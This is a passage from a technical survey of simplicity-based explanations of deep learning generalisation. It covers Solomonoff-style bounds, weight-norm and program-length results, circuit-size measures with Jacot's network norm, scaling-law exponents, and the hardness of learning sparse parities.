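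This bound is useful only if the world contains regularities that a short and fast program can capture. Bushnaq observes that people predict many things well with a practical amount of computation, but says he doesn't know why this is possible. The bounded learner is also far from practical because it still has to run every program within its limits, and the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length.

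### From program length to weight volume

The same proof works for a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are the weights of a network. Let the prior be uniform over a region of weight space with volume V. Choose any setting w in that region and a tolerance ε, and let V_ε(w) be the volume of all settings whose log-probabilities are within ε bits of those of w for every input and label. These settings give N labels a joint probability at least 2^(−εN) times the probability that w gives them, and they hold a share V_ε(w)/V of the prior. Therefore

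total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w + εN + log₂(V / V_ε(w)).

The last term, which replaces the program length, is the number of bits needed to locate w precisely enough to compute nearly the same function. If it is 5,000 and ε is 0.001, the learner's total loss over a million labels is at most 6,000 bits more than w's, or 0.006 bits per label. The term is large unless many weight settings compute nearly the same function as w. If each of a million weights had to lie within a particular thousandth of its range, the term would be about ten million bits.

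Unlike Watanabe's results, this bound holds for every N and does not require the truth to be realizable or the inputs to come from one source. But it needs a stricter definition of "nearly the same function". The learning coefficient measures how the volume shrinks when the error is averaged over the training distribution, while V_ε(w) includes only settings that agree with w on every possible input.

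A classifier with one weight w, which gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), shows how strict this is. Changing w by a small amount Δ can change a log-probability by nearly |xΔ| nats. If x can be as large as 100, w has to be a hundred times as precise as when x stays between −1 and 1, which adds about 6.6 bits to the bound. If x has no limit, no change in w is small enough, so V_ε(w) is zero and the bound is vacuous. Bushnaq suggests counting only inputs that the system could actually meet, such as images below a certain brightness. Nobody has measured this volume for a real network, and he lists it as an open question whether the sampling methods for the learning coefficient would work for it.

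### Two conjectures about translation

The two bounds have the same form, but that does not make the two priors alike. Bushnaq asks whether moving from programs to networks changes a learner as little as moving from one programming language to another. If machine A can simulate machine B, every program for B also runs on A once it has the simulator in front of it. Learning with A therefore adds at most the length of the simulator to the bound, as long as A has enough extra time and memory. He states a conjecture for each direction of translation:

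1. A learner that uses programs predicts about as well as any setting w of a network. The additional loss is at most the log-volume term for w plus the number of bits needed to describe the network's architecture as a program.
2. A learner that uses networks predicts about as well as any program within the time and memory limits. The additional loss is at most the program's length plus the number of bits needed to specify, in the network's weights, a simulator for the machine that runs it.

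Bushnaq expects something like the first conjecture to be true, because a computer with enough time can simulate any network to any desired precision. He thinks the second is false for many architectures. In his proof, a network can be any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials of a fixed degree. Such polynomials cannot simulate a computer, so most programs have no equivalent polynomial of that degree.

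The second conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a computer with limited time and memory, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bushnaq at first thought this ability would be enough, but proving the conjecture for transformers was harder than he expected. He now suspects the architecture may need some further property. The second conjecture is the one that matters for explaining deep learning, since it would give networks a guarantee like Solomonoff's.

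### The smallest weights that compute a function

Engineers usually train networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that in one kind of network, small weights correspond to short programs. The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, adding one position to its working memory on each pass, until it signals that it has finished. Its weights are multiples of a fixed step δ within a fixed range.

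Let W be the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' sizes, divided by δᵖ. With p = 2 this is the usual sum of squares, measured so that a weight of size δ counts as 1. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K, Musat proves that the smallest W of any network that computes f satisfies

W_min ~ K / log₂K,

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows.

The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to W, so there are at most W of them. Units with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing and can go, which leaves matrices with at most about W rows and W columns. To describe such a matrix, one lists how many nonzero weights each row has, then gives the column of each, which takes log₂W bits per weight. The row counts and the values of the weights add only a constant number of bits per unit of W. With a fixed program that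 simulates looped transformers, this gives

K ≤ W·log₂W + O(W),

so W cannot be much smaller than K/log₂K.

The second half turns a program into a network, which has to store about log₂K bits per weight even though each weight has only a few possible values. Musat stores the information in the positions of the nonzero weights. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix with exactly three entries equal to δ and the rest zero has 560 possible patterns, so the choice of pattern stores about 9 bits, or 3 bits per nonzero weight. In a larger and sparser matrix, each nonzero weight has more possible positions and so stores more bits.

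For a program of K bits, Musat uses a matrix with about K/(log₂K)² rows and columns. Two counters in the network track the current row and column, and on each pass the network reads one entry and moves to the next. The circuit for this needs weights in proportion to the matrix's width, which becomes negligible next to K/log₂K as K grows. Once the network has copied the whole pattern into its working memory, a fixed set of weights decodes the program and runs it on the input.

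### How large the numbers are

For K equal to one million bits, the asymptotic formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size. The explicit construction uses a 2,518 × 2,518 matrix, and its leading term is about 375,000 such weights, or 7.5 times as many. Part of this difference comes from rough counting in the proof, because about 146,000 nonzero entries in a matrix of this size already allow 2^1,000,000 patterns. The reading circuit adds up to about 28,000 weights. The network also needs 6.3 million passes to read its own matrix before it can start processing the input.

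The first half of the proof is also imprecise at this size. It gives a lower bound of about 62,700 weights if the O(W) term is ignored, but ten more bits of description per weight would reduce the bound to about 40,000. The construction approaches the limit slowly because it stores log₂K − 4·log₂log₂K bits per weight instead of log₂K. Even for a program of a trillion bits, the construction's leading term is more than twice the asymptotic value.

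The first half also gives a generalisation bound, since a short description of the network is all that an Occam bound needs. For n independent examples from one source, with probability at least 99%, every looped transformer that fits them all and always halts has an error rate below

(W·log₂W + C·W + ln 100) / n,

where C is a constant that Musat does not calculate. The size of the network does not appear. If W is 50,000 and we leave out the term with C, the bound guarantees 1% error from about 78 million examples.

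For an ordinary dense network, W is much larger than this. Suppose it has a million weights of typical size 0.02, stored in steps of 0.001. With p = 2, each weight adds 400 to W, so W is 400 million and the bound is about 11 billion bits. Writing out every weight between −1 and 1 at the same precision takes only 11 million bits. The norm gives a useful bound for networks with coarse weights that are nearly all zero, but weight decay doesn't usually produce such networks.

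### Why the theorem does not describe training

Musat also considers training that minimises the loss plus a penalty on W, with the strength of the penalty suited to the complexity of the task. Musat concludes that the global minimum then compresses the data almost as well as the combination of a program and its remaining errors with the shortest total length. This holds only as the complexity of the task grows without limit, and the minimum is over networks of every size. Musat says that the result concerns global optima and doesn't cover the dynamics of training.

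The theorem also does not imply that random weights favour short programs. Musat considered larger and larger looped transformers with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability that a network's norm is below any fixed value approaches zero. If the expected number stays finite, the nonzero weights are so scattered that almost no network produces an output. To produce one, a network needs a unit with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero connection to the readout. In a network with a billion weights, of which 100 are nonzero on average, the chance that such a unit exists is at most about 1 in 50,000.

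This bears on Bushnaq's second conjecture because looped transformers can simulate any computer. That ability clearly isn't enough when the expected number of nonzero weights is finite. Musat leaves open what functions random networks compute when that number is infinite, as it is under the uniform prior.

The two measures of simplicity differ widely in Musat's construction. Its norm is small, but it takes up a tiny share of the weight space because nearly every entry of the stored matrix has to be exactly zero. If every entry were equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the exact pattern for a million-bit program would have a probability of about 2^(−10,000,000). Other networks that compute the same function might take up a much larger volume, but the theorem does not provide them.

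Giving each function a weight that falls exponentially with W_min also fails to turn the norm into a prior. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, while W_min grows only like K/log₂K, so the weights would add up to infinity. Musat's class of small-norm networks is still a candidate that meets the first two requirements for a characterisation, because it is defined without reference to training and comes with a bound. It lacks an argument that gradient descent finds such networks.

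### Training for a short description

Engineers could instead train networks directly to have short descriptions. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) study objectives that add the number of bits needed to describe a transformer to the number needed to correct its predictions. They prove that some of these objectives are asymptotically optimal. This means that for any dataset, the minimum total is within a constant of what the best program could achieve in the same time and memory, and the constant does not depend on the data.

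In the basic construction, a sequence of extra inputs at the start of the transformer's context stores a program, and fixed weights interpret it. The number of layers grows with the time limit, and the context length grows with the memory limit. The prior penalizes each of these transformers by the length of its program and excludes all other transformers. This proves that a suitable prior exists, but only by copying a prior over programs onto a small subset of networks.

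Shaw and colleagues therefore constructed a second objective that works with gradient descent. It gives each weight a probability distribution instead of one value and penalizes divergence from a prior, as Dziugaite and Roy's bound does. The prior is a mixture of bell curves that groups of weights share and training can adjust. Weights that cluster around a few values have short descriptions. This objective is also asymptotically optimal.

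They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They trained transformers on short strings, tested them on longer ones, and compared the results with a solution whose weights they had worked out by hand.

| Starting weights | Objective | Description length of the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
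| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The solution that generalises scores much better on the objective, with a description about 3,200 times shorter, but training from random weights did not find it. Training failed in a similar way on a simpler network, where the learned prior had collapsed into a single bell curve and left the weights no separate values to cluster around. Shaw and colleagues suggest this collapse as one possible cause. A better optimiser might avoid this, but the experiment shows that gradient descent can fail to find a short description even when the objective explicitly rewards one.

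### Short in which language?

All these results measure program length on a particular machine. Let s be a string of a million coin flips, whose shortest program on an ordinary machine U has about a million bits. Define a machine V that prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise removes a leading 1 and runs the rest on U. V is as universal as U, but on V the complexity of s is one bit, and every other string's complexity is at most one bit higher than on U.

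The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Complexities on two universal machines differ by at most a constant, because each machine can simulate the other. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this helps only if we fix both machines and then let the data grow. For a given dataset, the choice of machine can change the complexity by any amount. A constant of a million bits becomes negligible as the data grow without bound, but it makes a guarantee useless for a classifier trained on 50,000 images.

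Sterkenburg also denies that Solomonoff induction avoids assumptions. It succeeds if a computable process generates the data, which is a weak assumption about the world. One could instead claim only that the learner does as well as any method people could use, since people can use only computable methods. But Hilary Putnam's argument shows that no computable learner can do this. Given any computable predictor, we can compute its probabilities for the next bit and choose a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Repeating this produces a computable sequence on which the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, while a program that generates the sequence has zero loss. A learner that matches every computable predictor must therefore be uncomputable, so nobody can use it.

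He is also sceptical of the appeal to simplicity. The same family of learners has equivalent definitions that don't involve program length. The learners succeed because they give some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and it isn't clear what a preference for short programs adds to that explanation.

Among defenders, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present Solomonoff induction as a way past the problems of earlier attempts to formalise inductive reasoning. Bushnaq replies that the simulators that translate between commonly used machines are typically short. That is a reasonable answer to contrived machines like V, but it does not establish how many bits it takes to translate from programs to a particular network.

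### Simplicity relative to what one already knows

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that simplicity is relative and try to make this harmless. They begin by strengthening the no-free-lunch argument. Suppose an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 satisfies f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these values if we take remainders after division by 19, but they differ at 0, where their values are 0 and 9.

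The first function belongs to the class of straight lines, and the second to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each class contains only 361 functions, so we cannot use the bound for finite classes to choose between the two functions. Preferring lines because they have worked before requires predicting which kind of function the next problem will involve, which is itself a learning problem to which the no-free-lunch theorem applies. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same objection to Goldblum and colleagues, who argued from the observation that real datasets compress well.

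Their answer is to measure programs on a machine that can look up everything the learner already has access to, such as its stored files, software libraries and the languages it knows. They call this the learner's information vantage point. A program that fetches a pretrained model with one command is then short, while one that contains next year's share prices is long. Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction from this vantage point with any rival predictor:

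loss of the learner − loss of the rival ≤ information about the data in the rival's code + a constant.

The information term is the number of bits the learner would save on the data if it could also read the rival's code, so information it can already access does not count. A rival whose code contains the answers to 10,000 unpredictable yes-or-no questions can beat the learner by 10,000 bits. A rival whose code contains a million random numbers unrelated to the data has a long program but gains almost nothing from the extra length. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short procedure, even a randomized one, cannot be expected to produce a predictor with much of this information. An engineer can therefore beat the learner by a wide margin only by using information the learner lacked.

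This is a good reply to the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary, because a short reference is enough to invoke any language the learner can use. A small constant still depends on the underlying machine. But the theorem doesn't show that the world favours short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the learner will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative would do much better. Their claim is weaker than the one Sterkenburg attacks, and it still concerns a learner that nobody can run.

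The theorem also requires the learner to predict probabilities. If the learner must commit to one answer each time and is scored by its number of mistakes, some sequence makes every answer wrong, even though one of two simple strategies, always answering 0 or always answering 1, would be right at least half the time on that sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues think such sequences are unlikely to arise naturally, but they do not yet have a bound for this case.

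A network's architecture and starting weights already fix which functions are easy to express, so there is no language left to choose. We still need to know how closely the resulting bias matches that of a general-purpose computer. Ebtekar and colleagues find the evidence suggestive. They cite Buzaglo and colleagues' proof that wide networks often compute the same functions as narrow ones, and a result by Jacot that connects weight norms to circuits. They leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and how practical training methods affect it.

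### Is deep learning program synthesis?

Zach Furman argued in a 2026 essay that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, which means automatically constructing a program from examples of what it should do. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob debate a closely related idea. Bushnaq offers a deliberately simplified account in which weight settings play the role of programs. In this account, gradient descent is a low-compute approximation to Bayesian learning with a prior that favours simple functions, because they leave more weights free.

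Hänni and Vaintrob object mainly to the last step. Gradient descent changes a network a little at a time, so it can reach a solution only if a path of gradual improvements leads there from a typical starting point. Their example is a network that must learn which of its inputs determine a parity. This problem has a short solution that is easy to find with linear algebra but hard for networks to learn. Vaintrob concludes that training favours efficient solutions only among those close to what the network already computes. In his view, the solution that a Bayesian learner would favour is not learnable in any interesting practical case.

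Bushnaq agrees that what gradient descent can find matters a great deal, but argues that small steps can still lead far over time because what a system has learned affects which problems it tries next. For example, a person who wants to build a car can first work out a design in an idealised setting and then adapt it to real conditions. This may describe how a capable system thinks, but it does not show that training a network on a fixed dataset approximates Solomonoff induction.

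Hänni also objects that the explanation based on free weights would apply to very wide networks in the kernel limit. These networks have a prior over functions too, but by his rough calculations they generalise more like a fitted polynomial than like a search over programs. An explanation of deep learning therefore has to identify what ordinary networks have that these lack. He suggests it may be the ability to learn intermediate results and build on them.

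Some evidence does suggest a resemblance. Vaintrob and others have studied networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group. Their work so far suggests that such a network contains many small circuits, each only somewhat better than guessing, and adds up their outputs. Hänni compares this to Solomonoff induction, which averages over all programs that still fit the data. He also thinks the right description of the circuits might be a prior that one could write down.

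Hänni doubts, however, that programs are the right hypotheses for ordinary networks. A short program can run for a trillion steps, while a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation on each input. A function can therefore have a short program but no small circuit, in which case no network of reasonable size can compute it. Musat's theorem avoids this problem only because looped transformers can run for as long as they need. For networks without loops, Hänni expects a prior over circuits to match much more closely.

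## Does training search for small circuits?

Each node in a Boolean circuit computes AND, OR or NOT of earlier values. Each node runs once per input, so the circuit performs a fixed number of operations on each input, as a neural network without loops does. Circuit size, the number of nodes in the smallest circuit that computes a function, may therefore be a better measure than program length of how simple the function is for a network.

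### Short programs without small circuits

SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. A program that applies it a trillion times in a row is barely longer than one that applies it once. A circuit for a single application takes more than 100,000 nodes. For the repeated version, nobody knows a circuit much smaller than a chain of a trillion copies, which has over 10^17 nodes. The repeated function therefore counts as simple under a prior over programs, although no known network of practical size could compute it.

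Every small circuit has a short program, because a list of its nodes is one. Each node in a circuit of size T has one of three types and at most two inputs, so there are at most about (3T²)^T such circuits. The bound for finite classes then implies that a learner that fits its data with a 1,000-node circuit needs about 1.5 million examples for 1% error with 99% confidence. Small circuits therefore meet the first two requirements for a characterisation.

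Hänni expects circuits to match networks more closely than programs do, and also finds it plausible, though less clear, that some prior over circuits is more correct philosophically or physically than one over programs. Bushnaq treats the network as a computer with limited time. That limit removes much of the disagreement, because one can unroll a program that stops after t steps into a circuit with not many more than t nodes.

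One weakness of circuit size is that it counts a repeated computation every time it occurs. A convolutional network stores one filter and applies it at thousands of positions, and a transformer applies the same weights to every token. A program can describe the filter once, but a circuit needs a copy for each position. For these architectures, the right measure of complexity probably lies between program length and circuit size.

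### Networks that are logical formulas

One small family of two-layer networks corresponds exactly to logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are ORs of ANDs. These networks have true-or-false inputs and ternary weights (−1, 0 or 1). Each hidden unit's threshold is set so that the unit switches on only if every input with weight 1 is true and every input with weight −1 is false, so it computes an AND. The output unit switches on whenever any hidden unit does, so the network computes an OR of those ANDs. For example, "(A and not B) or C" takes two hidden units with three nonzero incoming weights in total.

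Mingard and others used this correspondence in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (2025) to trace how a network's prior and the features it learns lead to generalisation. Counting the formulas also gives a good guarantee. With 100 inputs, each entry in a formula is one of 200 conditions and may or may not begin a new AND, so at most 400^20 formulas have 20 entries. About 12,400 examples are then enough for 1% error with 99% confidence.

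Ternary weights have no gradient, so Mingard and others trained these networks with a Monte Carlo method, which tries random changes to the weights. Two layers are also a severe restriction. A formula of this type needs 524,288 ANDs to decide whether an odd number of 20 inputs are true, while a circuit that reuses intermediate results needs 76 nodes.

### Circuit size at a given error

The most ambitious attempt to connect deep networks to circuits is by Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, which first appeared in November 2025. Networks output real numbers, which a circuit can only approximate with binary digits. Jacot therefore defines C(f, ε) as the size of the smallest circuit whose root-mean-square error in approximating f is at most ε. He then asks how fast this size grows as the permitted error shrinks. A function has rate γ if, for some number M and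 every ε,

C(f, ε) ≤ (M/ε)^γ.

The smallest such M, which we can call the circuit norm, measures the complexity of f at that rate. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 2^γ, which is 4 for γ = 2 and about half a million for γ = 19. For functions with d inputs, k derivatives, and no other known structure, γ is about d/k.

### Why averages become cheap

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Jacot proved that if γ is greater than 2, the set of functions with small circuits is convex up to a constant factor in circuit size. Averaging 1,000 functions appears to need 1,000 circuits, but the average needs a circuit at most a constant factor larger than the bound for a single function, however many functions are averaged.

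The proof replaces the full average with a random sample, whose error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. Sampling whole functions would use more nodes than necessary, because each one would need a circuit of full accuracy. Jacot splits each function into a rough approximation and a series of increasingly fine corrections, a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo. The correction at level k has size about 2^(−k) and needs about 2^(γk) nodes. Fine corrections are small, so a few samples of them are enough. The table shows the numbers for γ = 4 and an error of about 1/32, leaving out constant factors.

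| Level | Size of correction | Nodes for each | Samples | Total nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 16 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 256 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4,096 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 8 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The total is about 2.1 million nodes, twice the number needed for one function at full accuracy, whether the average covers a thousand functions or a billion. At least one choice of samples does as well as the typical choice, so a fixed circuit of this size exists. When γ is below 2, the rough levels account for most of the nodes instead, and the total is about 1/ε², as in ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. For γ = 1 and the same error, that is about 1,000 nodes, compared with 32 for a single function. Jacot therefore calls γ > 2 the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime.

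The constant factor makes the set only nearly convex. For γ = 19, the constant in Jacot's proof is about 3 for the circuit norm. Raised to the power γ, it becomes a factor of about 4 billion in the number of nodes, although Jacot notes that part of his count is very loose.

No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit does much better than trying them all. A convex problem is more attractive because it has no bad local minima, but solving it can still be slow. Jacot constructs a list of simple functions, one for each circuit and grid size, whose weighted averages approximately fill the set of continuous functions with a small circuit norm. An algorithm could add functions from this list one at a time, but their number grows exponentially with circuit size, so in the worst case the search still takes more than polynomial time. Jacot suggests that if the target is a sum of many small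 circuits, the time might be exponential only in the size of the largest.

### A weight norm for residual networks

A circuit is a discrete object, so gradient descent cannot adjust it gradually. Jacot therefore looks for a quantity that one can compute from a network's weights and that limits the size of the equivalent circuit. He studies residual networks, in which layer ℓ computes

α_ℓ = α_(ℓ−1) + W_ℓ·ReLU(V_ℓ·α_(ℓ−1)),

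where α_ℓ is the list of values after layer ℓ, W_ℓ and V_ℓ are weight matrices, and an extra value fixed at 1 supplies the biases.

The idea comes from pruning, the removal of connections from a trained network. Let sᵢ be the root-mean-square rate at which the output changes with weight θᵢ. Suppose we delete connections at random, are more likely to keep those with a large |θᵢ|·sᵢ, and scale up the survivors to keep the average output the same. To a first approximation, an error of ε then requires only about (R/ε)² connections, where

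R = Σᵢ |θᵢ|·sᵢ.

A network with R = 10 can therefore be cut to about 10,000 connections with an error of 0.1, whether it started with a million or a billion. Unlike many of the flatness measures behind PAC-Bayes bounds, R also doesn't change when we rescale a ReLU unit, because each rate sᵢ shrinks as its weight grows.

The first approximation is not enough for a proof, so Jacot's theorem uses a stricter version, which we can call the network norm:

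R(θ)^(2/3) = Σ_ℓ ‖D_ℓ |W_ℓ| |V_ℓ| C_(ℓ−1)‖₁^(2/3) + similar terms for the input and output matrices.

‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. C_(ℓ−1) contains the largest size each input to the layer can reach, and D_ℓ contains a factor for each of the layer's outputs. The factors must be large enough that the network's output never changes by more than the layer's outputs do after they are multiplied by the factors. R(θ) uses the factors that make the total smallest. A weight therefore adds a lot to the norm if it is large, receives large values and strongly affects the network's output.

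### From a million nodes to a million million

The theorem bounds the network norm from both sides. Write M_γ(f) for the circuit norm of f at rate γ. Let R_ω(f) be the corresponding measure for networks, which is finite if residual networks can approximate f to any error ε with R(θ) growing no faster than ε^(1−ω). Finally, let H_α(f) be the smallest constant for which f changes by at most H_α(f) times the distance between two inputs raised to the power α. For any ω > 1, apart from constants and an arbitrarily small change in the rates,

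M_2ω(f) + H_(1/ω)(f) ≤ R_ω(f) ≤ M_ω(f) + H_(1/ω)(f).

The lower bound comes from pruning a network down to a circuit. For the upper bound, Jacot turns circuits into a network by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign. The upper bound measures circuits more strictly, using their worst error over all inputs and a count that favours circuits with few layers. Jacot thinks these differences probably come from his method of proof.

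The two sides do not match, because the rate is 2ω on the left and ω on the right. Suppose ω = 3 and the permitted error is 0.01. The best circuit then has about (1/0.01)³, or a million, nodes. The construction turns it into a network whose norm R(θ) is about (1/0.01)², or 10,000. Pruning a network with that norm to the same error gives a circuit of about (10,000/0.01)², or a trillion, nodes. Minimising the norm therefore guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most about the square of the optimal size.

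This gap greatly weakens any guarantee. By the count of circuits above, about 2.9 billion examples are enough to guarantee 1% error with a million-node circuit, but with a trillion-node circuit the guarantee requires about 5.6 quadrillion.

The continuity terms also matter. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a tiny circuit but an infinite H, so the theorem gives it no finite network norm. The network norm therefore measures a mixture of simplicity and smoothness. Jacot suspects that the squared gap may have a similar cause and arise only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular.

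### Functions built from small parts

The gap is much smaller for a large family of functions that Tomaso Poggio and others call compositionally sparse. These are functions built from a modest number of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. In a 2025 position paper, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Dubach and Poggio argue that a theory of deep learning must include this property.

Their case starts from an approximation result that Poggio, Mhaskar and others published in 2017. A network with one hidden layer needs about ε^(−n/m) units to approximate a general function of n inputs with m derivatives to error ε. If the function is a binary tree of two-input functions, a deep network with the same structure needs only about (n − 1)·ε^(−2/m). For 32 inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, that is about 310 units instead of 10^16.

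Jacot's norm works well on such functions. If each part has d inputs and k derivatives, the best possible rate is d/k, and a small norm guarantees a rate of (d + 3)/k. For parts with ten inputs and two derivatives, the best possible rate is 5, the guaranteed rate is 6.5, and the rate under the squared gap is 10.

One objection to the position is that compositional sparsity excludes very little. Any computation that finishes in polynomial time can be written as a circuit whose nodes have at most two inputs, so every efficiently computable function qualifies, including functions that cryptographers designed to be unlearnable. Compositional sparsity may explain why deep networks can represent useful functions compactly, but some other property must distinguish the functions they can learn. Jacot also objects that this work counts nonzero weights, a discrete quantity that training has no clear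 way to minimise, and so has mostly failed to describe training.

### What rate do language models have?

Jacot also derives how fast the error falls with the number of examples N. A circuit that approximates the target to error ε has about ε^(−γ) nodes, and choosing among circuits of that size adds a squared error of about ε^(−γ)/N. The two contributions balance when the mean squared error is about

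N^(−2/(2+γ)).

Researchers can measure this exponent without knowing any circuit. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and others found that the test loss of language models fell as N^(−0.095), where N is the amount of training data. Jacot concludes that γ is about 18. Solving 2/(2+γ) = 0.095 gives 19.05, and 18 would correspond to an exponent of 0.1, but both values are far above 2.

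The estimate depends heavily on how low the loss can go. Jacot's formula describes an error that falls to zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose ten times as much data lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.80, which gives an exponent of about 0.097. If 0.50 of that loss is unavoidable, the avoidable part falls from 0.50 to 0.30, so the exponent is 0.22 and γ is only 7. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) accounts for unavoidable loss and reports a data exponent of 0.28, which gives a γ of about 5 under the formula. The formula also applies to squared error, whereas these measurements use logarithmic loss.

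All these values are above 2, and so is any γ derived from an exponent below ½. But the formula assumes that training finds nearly the smallest circuit. If training finds much larger ones, the loss will fall slowly even when the target has a low γ, so the measurements don't prove that language is in the convex regime.

Pretraining loss has fallen considerably since 2020. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that its models' average loss per token on the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

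OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and partly to automation. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it also falls over time.

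These curves do not give a new value of γ, because they plot loss against dates instead of amounts of data. If the 2020 exponent applied to OpenAI's code with no floor, a fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would take about 16 times as much data. Loss can therefore fall faster each year because data and computing power grow faster or methods improve, even if the exponent stays the same. OpenAI also says it doesn't know the floor for its dataset, which is needed to estimate γ properly.

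With γ = 19, the constants and logarithms in Jacot's generalisation bound keep it vacuous until there are about 10^33 examples, for a function whose circuit norm equals its largest output. With γ = 4, the bound stops being vacuous at about 50 million examples. The predicted exponent may still be informative, but the theorem does not limit the error of a real language model.

### Does gradient descent minimise the norm?

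Jacot takes his results to suggest that training residual networks greedily minimises circuit size, but he does not prove that gradient descent minimises the network norm, even approximately. Engineers do not minimise this norm explicitly either. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, regardless of how strongly each one affects the output. Musat's theorem on weight norms and program length also concerns the best possible weights, and does not show that training finds them.

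The convexity does not carry over directly to training, because it applies to functions, while gradient descent changes weights. Placing two networks side by side and averaging their outputs gives the average of their functions, but a network of fixed width may be too narrow to hold both. The norm is also not convex in the weights, because the factor that multiplies each weight depends on the other weights.

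The strict norm is also awkward to differentiate, since it depends on the largest values that can occur inside the network. The simpler sum Σ|θᵢ|·sᵢ is differentiable and gives a convex measure on functions, but its link to circuit size rests on the first-order pruning argument. In future work, Jacot aims to find a measure that is both differentiable and convex and has similar bounds on both sides. He hopes to use it to prove that gradient descent on very wide networks converges to an approximately smallest circuit.

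## Can gradient descent find the simple function when one exists?

Jacot hopes to prove convergence to an approximately smallest circuit, but for some targets this would take an infeasible amount of time unless much of modern cryptography is insecure. These targets have short programs and small circuits, and a few thousand examples are enough to determine them, but no known efficient method finds them. They are a problem for every account of deep learning as a preference for simple functions, because such a preference doesn't help if training can't find the simple function.

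### Ten inputs out of a hundred

The standard example is sparse parity. Each input consists of 100 random bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of 10 particular bits are 1. The learner does not know which 10, and there are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose them. This means 44 bits are enough to specify the target, and a circuit with 36 nodes computes it. The bound for finite classes guarantees 1% error with 99% confidence from about 3,500 noiseless examples. Because the inputs are random, a wrong choice of bits agrees with the label only half the time, so 51 examples are enough to rule out every wrong choice with 99% confidence.

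Without noise, the target is also easy to compute from the examples. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknown bits, one per input, indicating whether that input is relevant. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, solves the system in about a million elementary operations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this works for every parity, sparse or not.

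If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 440 examples still determine the target, because only the right choice of bits agrees with about 90% of the labels. But elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate. The sum of 50 equations is correct with probability 50.0007%, barely better than chance. With 100 inputs, one can instead draw 100 examples at random, hope that all their labels are correct, and solve for the target. This takes about 130,000 attempts, which a laptop can manage, but with 1,000 inputs the same method takes more than 10^45.

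The difficulty is therefore how the running time grows. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm learns a noisy parity of k out of n bits in time n^(o(k)), even with unlimited examples, so the exponent of every known algorithm grows at least in proportion to k. Gregory Valiant's method uses fast matrix multiplication to improve on trying every subset. Its exponent is ωk/3, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI has proved that ω is exactly 2.25, which would lower the exponent of Valiant's method from about 0.79k to 0.75k.

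### Why averages reveal so little

Gradient descent adjusts weights using averages over examples, rather than by solving equations. In 1993 Michael Kearns defined the statistical query learner, which has access only to averages. It chooses a function q(x, y) of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over the data distribution with an error of up to τ. Such learners work well despite random label noise, but they cannot learn parities efficiently.

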